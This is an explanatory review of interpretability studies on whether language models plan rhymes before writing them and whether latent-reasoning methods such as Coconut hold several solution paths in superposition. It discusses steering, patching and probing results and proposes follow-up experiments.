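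Jacopin's logit-lens readings are weaker evidence. In Llama, rhyme words rank highly in layers 11 to 14 but disappear by the last layer, while in Gemma they appear at layer 14 and persist. Jacopin suggests that Llama, the shallower model, searches for a rhyme but never commits to one. This is a guess from two models, and the chess readings showed that a word can rank highly at a middle layer without being a candidate.

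### The last word and the line break

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used ten rhyme families, or groups of words that rhyme, and computed steering vectors from 85 first lines per family. To steer from family A to family B, they multiplied the difference between the two families' average activations by 1.5 and added it at a single token. Nearly all models then rhymed with B about as often as they normally rhymed correctly.

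The vector also changed the middle of the line. After "And stood for years, enduring", Gemma 2 9B would normally write "every trick", to rhyme with "brick". Steered towards "-ain", it wrote "sun and rain". Maar and colleagues tested whether the models' lines lead up to their rhymes. They deleted the first line and the last word, then had the model fill in the ending. Every model chose a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance, and steered lines led to their new rhyme about as well as normal lines led to theirs. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal, even in models with a billion parameters.

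Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, seem to contradict this. They trained probes on the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families to predict the word that would end the second line. In the largest model of each family, the probe did clearly better at the line break than at the first word after it. In Gemma-3, the accuracy gap grew with model size, from 0.11 to 0.38. But when they patched in activations from a line with a different rhyme, the line break mattered in only one of 14 models. The table shows how often the output took the new rhyme when they replaced one token's activations in every layer.

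| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

The line break in Qwen and Llama thus contains information about the rhyme, but the models hardly use it from that position. Ma and Rui note that the information may be there only because the line break attends to the word before it.

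Maar and colleagues steered while Ma and Rui patched, but this difference seems to affect the size of the result more than its location, so it may not explain the disagreement. When Ma and Rui repeated their experiment with steering vectors, they again found an effect at the line break in only one of the three large models they tried, Gemma-3-27B. The effect there was larger with steering, at 85% to 95%, compared with a peak of 63% for patching one layer.

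Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of token. Maar and colleagues used whichever position worked best for each model, usually the last word of the first line. When they compared positions, steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma 2, and their patches at the last word worked in most models. So the measurements largely agree, but the two groups differ on how much an effect at the last word proves.

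Changing the rhyme by editing the model's internal state proves little about planning on its own. If an edit makes "fright" look like "fear" to the model, it will rhyme with "fear" whether it picks the rhyme word immediately or eight words later, much as if the prompt had been changed. Maar and colleagues have stronger evidence, because the middle of the line also changes to suit the new rhyme. But they counted any word in the target rhyme family as a success, so "rain" and "pain" scored the same, and Ma and Rui's patching also measured only the rhyme family. Both studies show that a rhyme constraint affects the model, in some cases well before the rhyme, but neither shows that the model represents competing candidate words.

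Ma and Rui's results suggest that Gemma-3-27B copies the rhyme sound to the line break and picks a word later, even though it would be the best place to look for candidate words at the line break, as one of the open models most like Haiku. At about layer 30, patches stop working at the last word and start working at the line break. Five attention heads carry most of the information between the two positions, and patching only what they bring from the last word gave the new rhyme 57% of the time. Patching MLP outputs at the line break had no effect. In Haiku, the features that turned a sound into "rabbit" and "habit" stood in for MLPs, so if Gemma also worked out particular words at the line break, we might expect its MLPs there to matter.

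When Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens from attending to the line break, Gemma still planned and rhymed well by attending directly to the last word before it. The rhyme failed only when they blocked attention to both positions.

### Sounds and single words in Qwen-3

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model is planning only if its representation of a future word or concept causes it both to produce that word or concept later (forward planning) and to write a context that suits it (backward planning). They looked for both in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

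Their clearest case involves one planned word. Features for "accountant" were active before the 14-billion-parameter model continued "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an". Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely. When a model wrongly preferred "a", multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely. The prompts all pointed to a single answer, so representing a second would have been of little use to the models.

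Hanna and Ameisen found that models use features for sounds when completing couplets. Qwen-3 represents "-ayed" with one feature for the vowel and another for the final "d". When the researchers turned these features down at the end of the first line and turned up those from another couplet, the largest models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which shows forward planning for a sound. Without this intervention, the models rhymed correctly about 60% of the time.

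Steering also changed the middle of the line, but while it was still on, the models were as likely to reach the new rhyme from the old wording as from the new. Hanna and Ameisen therefore found little backward planning. Maar and colleagues found stronger evidence of it in a group of models that included Qwen3, and differences between the tests may partly explain the different results. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the wording of the second could favour a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering towards the new rhyme, which could have hidden a small effect of the wording.

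Splitting a rhyme into sounds also creates a binding problem. Suppose a model held two rhyme sounds at once, those of "made" and "night". The sum of their parts would be

(ay + d) + (igh + t) = (ay + t) + (igh + d)

which fits "late" and "ride" equally well. Even a perfect reading of the sounds wouldn't identify the two rhymes, let alone any words.

A few couplets from the 14-billion-parameter model did involve features for specific words. A feature for "night" was active shortly before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen activated such features while the models continued children's stories, the models often produced the corresponding word. The larger models more often built a suitable phrase around it. This looks like planning for one word over a short distance, but the experiments don't show two such words competing.

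### Finding separate words behind a rhyme

A feature for a particular word is some evidence that the model represents that word as a distinct candidate, but whether researchers find one depends partly on the dictionary they use. Jacopin used two dictionaries for the same Gemma model. In the one with about 426,000 features, those for rhyming words fell into 35 groups by sound, while in the one with 2.5 million, each of 209 words had its own feature. Larger dictionaries tend to split features, so a "light" feature may be a narrower piece of the rhyme feature that the model never processes separately.

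Comparing first lines that share a rhyme but suggest different words would better show whether the line break represents words or only a rhyme sound. "She lit a lamp against the night" suggests "light" as the next line's ending, and "The airport stayed awake all night" suggests "flight". A pure rhyme feature should be equally active after both. If the line break represents words, "light" should be stronger after the lamp line and "flight" after the airport line, while rhymes that fit neither, such as "bite", stay weak. To show that both words are present at once, a researcher would need to find both in a single run, using a line that suits both.

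The subject of the line could still produce this pattern, because mentioning a lamp makes the word "light" likely even outside a poem. Ending the line in "dark" instead of "night" would keep the subject but change the rhyme. If the signal for "light" is just as strong after "dark", it reflects the mention of a lamp rather than a planned ending.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a tool, the Jacobian lens, that would allow a causal test. It starts from a matrix J, which records how a small change in an activation vector h affects the final layer at that token and later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. Applying J before the output step gives

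lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

where W is the model's output matrix and norm is its usual rescaling. The result is a ranked list of words that the vector tends to make the model write, now or later. Each word has its own direction, so a researcher can measure h along the directions for two words, swap the two values and leave the rest of the vector alone.

If the line break token represented only the rhyme, "light" and "flight" should have about the same value there, and swapping their values would do almost nothing. If the values were 0.8 and 0.3, swapping them should make the model write towards "flight". That would show that the difference between the words matters, but not that the model held the weaker one as an alternative it could use. To test that, the researcher could suppress "light" in two sets of runs, leaving "flight" at 0.3 in one and setting it to zero in the other, without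 changing the rhyme features in either. If the model used "flight" much more often when its value stayed at 0.3, the stored word must have contributed, since the rhyme was the same in both sets.

A similar test could use questions with two good answers instead of rhymes. Maar and colleagues wrote some for their own steering experiments, such as "What large mammal is endangered?", which suits both "elephant" and "whale". Several words again meet the condition "large endangered mammal", so the researcher would have to find a separate representation of each animal at the question mark. The article "an" or "a" would show the model's choice one token before the noun, and strengthening the more weakly represented animal should change the article.

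## Several routes mixed in one latent thought

Language models usually solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. If two next steps look equally good, the model has to choose one to write, and only that one goes back in as input. In latent reasoning, the model feeds back a vector, called a latent thought, instead of a written word. This vector could carry both steps into the next round of computation. Researchers in this area call such a mixture of candidates a superposition. A latent thought seems a more promising place to find one than a line break, because a latent thought exists only to carry reasoning forward, while a line break has other uses in a text.

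### Feeding a vector back

In ordinary text generation, the model uses the last layer's vector, h, to pick one token. The next input is that token's embedding, a fixed vector that represents the token. *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning* (2025) points out that picking one token from a vocabulary of v passes on at most log₂(v) bits, which is less than 16 bits for a vocabulary of 50,000.

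Coconut, a method Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, skips the output step and uses h itself as the next input. Training begins with written solutions and replaces more of the written steps with latent thoughts at each stage. Hao and colleagues suggested that the model might then explore many paths in parallel, as in breadth-first search, which visits everything one step from the start, then everything two steps away, and so on.

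Soft Thinking, a method from 2025, needs no training. It builds the next input as a weighted sum of token embeddings, which Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition*, write as

next input = Σ pₖ eₖ

where eₖ is the embedding of token k and pₖ is the probability the model gave it. If the model gives "left" 60% and "right" 40%, the next input is 0.6·e(left) + 0.4·e(right). This guarantees a mixture at the input, but the layers above may or may not treat it as two options.

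### One vector for every node reached so far

In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) worked out exactly how a mixture of routes could perform a search. The model receives a list of one-way connections between nodes, a starting node and two possible destinations, and must identify the only destination that can be reached. They proved that a two-layer transformer can solve this task in as many latent steps as the longest distance between two nodes. With written steps, the best known result for a fixed-depth transformer requires on the order of n² steps for n nodes.

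In the construction, the thought after c steps is

t_c = (1/√N) · (sum of the embeddings of all N nodes reachable within c steps)

A graph has five nodes, R, A, B, C and X, with connections R→A, R→B, A→C, B→C and X→C. The model must determine whether C or X can be reached from R.

| Latent step | Nodes reached | Latent thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | R | R |
| 1 | R, A, B | (R + A + B) / √3 |
| 2 | R, A, B, C | (R + A + B + C) / √4 |

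The model uses both layers to get from the first thought to the second. In the prompt, a marker token follows each connection, and the first layer copies the connection's start and end nodes onto that marker. The second layer compares the current thought with every start node. All node embeddings are at right angles to each other, so the thought has a dot product of about 0.58 with R, A and B and zero with X. The layer therefore attends to the four connections that start at R, A or B and adds their end nodes to the thought. If each connection gets a quarter of the attention, the weights become 0.58 for R, 0.83 for A and B, and 0.50 for C. An MLP then sets every weight above a small threshold to 1 and all others to 0. Rescaling the vector to length 1 gives each of the four nodes a weight of 0.5.

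At the end, the model compares the thought with the two possible destinations. C scores 0.5 and X scores zero, so the answer is C.

This vector records which nodes have been reached, but not the routes to them. If we delete the connection A→C, only one route leads to C. Attention then divides among three connections and C gets 0.33 instead of 0.50, but the threshold removes that difference and the second thought comes out exactly the same. The first thought doesn't change either, so no probe on the thoughts could detect whether the model had found one route to C or two, or which nodes they passed through. That information is still in the prompt's list of connections, and the question about reachability doesn't require it. One of the four components, R, isn't a possible next step, since the model started there.

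### Where the mixture could come from

A hand-built solution shows what a transformer can represent, but not what training produces, so Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer Coconut model from scratch. They used ProsQA, a set of logic questions that amount to finding a path through a graph, and the model answered nearly all of them correctly. The same two-layer model using written reasoning got about 75% right, and a 12-layer one got 83%. Guessing would get 50%.

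The trained model's attention roughly matched the construction. At the second step, connections from reached nodes received an average attention score of 0.71, compared with 0.03 for the rest. The average was higher for connections from the most recently reached nodes (1.00) and higher still for those on the best path (1.72). The model seems to have explored several routes while giving more weight to the right one.

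It is surprising that training produced this at all, because each training example showed only one path. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, offer an explanation based on one quantity, μ, which measures how strongly a thought attends to connections that start from nodes it contains. At μ = 0, the model attends to all connections alike and can't search. A very large μ causes a different problem. Suppose two reached nodes lead to P and only one leads to Q. In simplified form, P gets a score of 2μ and Q gets μ, so a softmax favours P by a factor of

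e^(2μ) / e^μ = e^μ

With μ = 1, P is about 2.7 times as likely as Q. With μ = 5, it is about 148 times as likely, and the loss is high whenever the path in the training example goes through Q. Zhu and colleagues prove that under Coconut training μ first rises and then stays bounded, which leaves comparable weight on several nodes. In earlier analyses of transformers without latent thoughts, the corresponding quantity grew without limit. The proof covers a simplified model that has already learned the copying step and uses attention without softmax.

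On this account, the mixture exists because the next node in the training example can't be identified from nearby connections, and spreading weight across several nodes avoids a large error. The weights therefore may not represent options under consideration.

### Pretrained models mostly lose the mixture

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues looked for mixtures in models that use Soft Thinking, in pretrained models fine-tuned with Coconut, and in small models trained with Coconut from the start. They found signs of mixtures only in the last group.

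The Soft Thinking experiments mainly used QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, on 500 mathematics problems. Every 50 steps, the model ran twice, once with the mixed input and once with only the embedding of the most likely token. The two sets of activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, compared with 0.998 for a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B. Logit-lens readings were also nearly identical, so the model behaved as if it had received a single token.

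Part of the reason is that there was little to mix. The weights in QwQ-32B had an average entropy of 0.18 nats, slightly less than a 95–5 split between two tokens. When the weight was spread more evenly, the competing tokens were often prepositions or punctuation marks. Even if a mixture of "(" and "{" survived, it would combine ways of writing a step rather than different plans.

To test more even mixtures, the researchers gave another model, Pythia-1B, equal blends of randomly chosen tokens. The logit lens showed probability spread over many tokens until the final layers, where it collapsed onto a few. This collapse didn't occur in a copy of the model with random weights, and it grew steadily during pretraining. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that training a model to predict the next token causes it to commit to one. This is plausible, but a model with a confident output could still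 represent several candidates in earlier layers, since two different plans can begin with the same word.

The fine-tuned Coconut models failed in another way. The researchers fine-tuned four pretrained models on ProsQA, then removed all the latent thoughts at test time.

| Fine-tuned model | With latent thoughts | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 93.3% | 92.3% |
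| SmolLM2-360M | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Accuracy fell by at most 1.0 point. Logit-lens readings of GPT-2 on five-step problems suggest why. The final answer dominated from the first latent position onward, whereas in a model with written reasoning, the next node on the path dominated first and the answer dominated only at the last step. The fine-tuned model had apparently found the answer while reading the question and then copied it forward.

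Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, found similar shortcuts in three of four latent reasoning methods on ProsQA. The exception was CoLaR, which trains each thought to match an average of the written tokens it replaces. Its accuracy fell to about chance without its thoughts. The thoughts mattered more on school arithmetic, where adding heavy random noise to a latent thought lowered the accuracy of a Coconut model based on Llama-3.2-1B from about 34% to about 20%.

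Cui and colleagues found that fine-tuned models can encode several candidates for a reasoning step in one latent thought, but that the models dropped some candidates before exploring them properly. They also found that supervising the thoughts closely makes the model depend on them but leaves less room for alternatives, while looser supervision allows richer thoughts that the model can more easily ignore. Finding alternatives in a latent thought is therefore poor evidence that the answer came from comparing them.

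### Training from scratch, and the effect of width

The small models that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained from scratch did depend on their latent thoughts. A two-layer model scored 94.5% with them and 13.8% without them. At intermediate steps, the correct next node had the most weight, but adjacent nodes that don't lead to the answer kept a substantial share. The same pattern appeared in models that first learned to solve the task with written steps, so learning to commit to tokens first doesn't always destroy the mixture.

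Removing the thoughts seems to disrupt the model as well as deprive it of information, so the size of that fall may not measure lost information alone. Guessing between the two named destinations would give 50% accuracy. A model at 13.8% must often name some other node or systematically prefer the wrong destination.

Adding layers did not remove the need for latent thoughts. With 12 layers and the same width, accuracy still fell from 91.2% to 34.1% without them. Width, the number of dimensions in each vector, mattered much more than depth. The researchers compared models that had about 15 million parameters each but different balances of width and depth, and averaged the results over three training runs.

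| Layers | Width | With latent thoughts | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 768 | 96.0% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 544 | 91.8% | 39.7% |
| 8 | 384 | 81.6% | 73.2% |
| 12 | 320 | 72.4% | 70.0% |

The deepest and narrowest model gained almost nothing from its thoughts. No model with a width of 64 or less exceeded 68.3%, however many layers it had. We would expect this if each thought holds many nodes at once, because the nodes overlap less in a wider vector. But this evidence is indirect, since width also gives a model more room for everything else it computes.

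### Three to four paths in arithmetic

*LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports mixtures in models that started from ordinary pretraining. Its method, Latent-SFT, compresses each short stretch of a written solution into a weighted sum of token embeddings and trains the model to produce those weights. With Llama-3.2-1B, it raised average accuracy on four arithmetic datasets from 53.8% to 55.8% and cut the reasoning from 56.5 steps to 10.3.

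A shorter chain could just be one solution in compressed form. To test for several, Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 write alternative solutions to each problem, then measured how well the latent steps matched each one. For solution m and latent step t, let mass(m, t) be the total probability that the step gives to the tokens in the corresponding part of the solution, counting only the model's top 100 tokens. Then

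score(m) = average over t of log mass(m, t)

P(m) = exp(score(m)) / Σ exp(score(j)), summed over all solutions j

N = exp(−Σ P(m) log P(m))

N is the effective number of solutions, which is 1 if all the evidence supports one solution and 4 if four solutions match equally well. Deng and colleagues treat N above 1.7 as a sign of parallel reasoning, and they set the threshold there because different solutions often share their opening steps. Most problems exceeded it, and N averaged roughly three to four. On average, the second-best solution had more than 0.6 times the share of the best.

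However, solutions to the same problem overlap well beyond their openings, since they use the same numbers and symbols and often the same final line. Suppose a model follows just one solution and gives its tokens a mass of 0.8 at every step. If three alternatives share enough tokens with it to get 0.5 each, the four shares are 0.35, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.22. N is then about 3.9, and the ratio of the second share to the first is 0.63. A single path can therefore produce numbers like those in the paper.

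Deng and colleagues removed alternatives with almost identical wording, which reduces the overlap but doesn't eliminate it. A better baseline would be the same measure applied to an ordinary written solution, compressed in the same way. That solution contains only one path, so any N well above 1 would show how much the shared tokens contribute.

### Does it help to see several solutions?

If latent thoughts can hold several routes, a model might learn more from seeing several valid solutions to each training problem. Suleymanzade, Bergmeister and Jegelka (2026), in *Limits of Continuous Chain-of-Thought in Multi-Step and Multi-Chain Reasoning*, tried this with 100,000 arithmetic problems, each with two to five solutions. Besides Coconut, they tested CODI, which trains a model's latent reasoning to match the activations of a teacher that writes out its steps.

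| Llama-3.2-1B trained with | One solution per problem | All solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 36.2% | 40.3% |
| Coconut | 18.6% | 16.1% |
| CODI | 24.8% | 24.1% |

Only written reasoning improved. The researchers blame averaging, at least for CODI. If two solutions put the teacher in states h₁ and h₂, and training penalises the squared distance from each equally often, the best single state for the student is

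h = (h₁ + h₂) / 2

They describe this as a blurred average that matches neither solution. But it has the same form as the mixtures in the graph construction, where (A + B)/√2 would be a good state. Later layers in the construction can pick out each node and expand it, whereas CODI's training doesn't ensure that later layers can do the same with two averaged solutions.

*Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a CODI model based on GPT-2, and counted a problem as solved if any of 512 sampled answers was right. On arithmetic, extra solutions made no real difference (52.3% solved without them, 52.0% with them). On advanced mathematics, they raised the share of problems solved from 28.4% to 37.0%. Accuracy on a single attempt fell slightly on both. All 512 answers to a problem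 came from the same latent thoughts, so the extra solutions led these thoughts to support a wider range of answers. The thoughts may have held several routes, or the model may have become less sure of one.

The researchers' method avoids the average by sampling a separate chain of latent thoughts for each attempt. It reached 54.7% on arithmetic and 39.8% on advanced problems. When they reused one sampled chain for all 512 attempts, it still reached 54.0% and 38.5%, so most of the advantage came from the training rather than from trying different chains.

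Kim and colleagues also averaged the embeddings of two written solutions, step by step, and asked a model for the answer. The model was right 99.99% of the time when both were correct solutions to the same problem, and 44.33% of the time when one belonged to a different problem. The second solution clearly affected the outcome, but we would also expect a result near 44% if the model used only one of the two, chosen at random. The 99.99% result doesn't show whether the model used both solutions, because both led to the same answer.

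### Two routes or one uncertain step

Weight on two next steps can mean that the model is pursuing both, or that it encodes uncertainty about which one is correct. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues describe their models trained from scratch as encoding uncertainty between the correct next step and others. Training rewards spreading weight in this way because each new thought has to predict the next node on a single demonstrated path.

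One result suggests that the weights do not only predict the training label. Zhu and colleagues trained another version of their graph model in which the label at each stage was a random node at the right distance from the start. If the weights only predicted this label, they would be equal across all those nodes. But this version favoured nodes on the best path, much as the original did, and was nearly as accurate. The weights may have come to reflect which nodes help with the final answer.

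To find out whether the model builds on both steps, researchers have to change the thought and look at the next one. *Linear steerability in continuous chain of thought reasoning*, a small project on LessWrong, did this with Zhu and colleagues' trained model by adding a node that the model could not have reached. Later thoughts moved on to the nodes that follow it, and with a strong enough edit they favoured the wrong destination on average. This supports the idea that each thought determines what the model expands next. However, the results varied widely between graphs, many of which differed from those in training, and the author never had the model produce its final answer. Adding a node also doesn't show how the model uses the nodes that it put in the thought itself.

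Removing a node from a latent thought would test whether the network represents the routes as distinct options. Suppose R leads to A and B, A leads only to C, and B leads only to E. The first thought gives weight to A and B, and the researcher subtracts one or both before the next step.

| Removed from the thought | If the model expands what the thought contains | If it forecasts each step afresh from the prompt |
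|---|---|---|
| B | C appears, E does not | C and E both appear |
| A | E appears, C does not | C and E both appear |
| A and B | Neither appears | C and E both appear |

The first pattern would show that A and B contribute separately to the search, but not that the thoughts contain two complete routes. Once two paths meet at a node, the thoughts could stop encoding how the model got there.

Arithmetic allows a more direct test of whether a latent thought mixes several routes or reflects uncertainty about one. In one problem that Deng and colleagues used, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs; she eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, which earns $18. Suppose a latent thought gives weight to both 13 and 12. The same weights could mean that the model has started two valid solutions, 16 − 3 = 13 and 16 − 4 = 12, or that it has started one and is unsure whether 16 − 3 is 13 or 12.

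The researcher could remove 13 and let the model continue. If 12 belongs to the second solution, the model still has to subtract 3, which leaves 9 eggs and an answer of $18. If 12 is a doubtful result for 16 − 3, the model will subtract 4, which leaves 8 eggs and an answer of $16. The researcher should also remove both numbers in a separate run. If the model still answers $18, it can recompute the solution from the prompt, and the first result is weak evidence about the thought. An answer of $16 after removing only 13 would be harder to interpret, because the model might have held both solutions without recording which subtraction produced which number.
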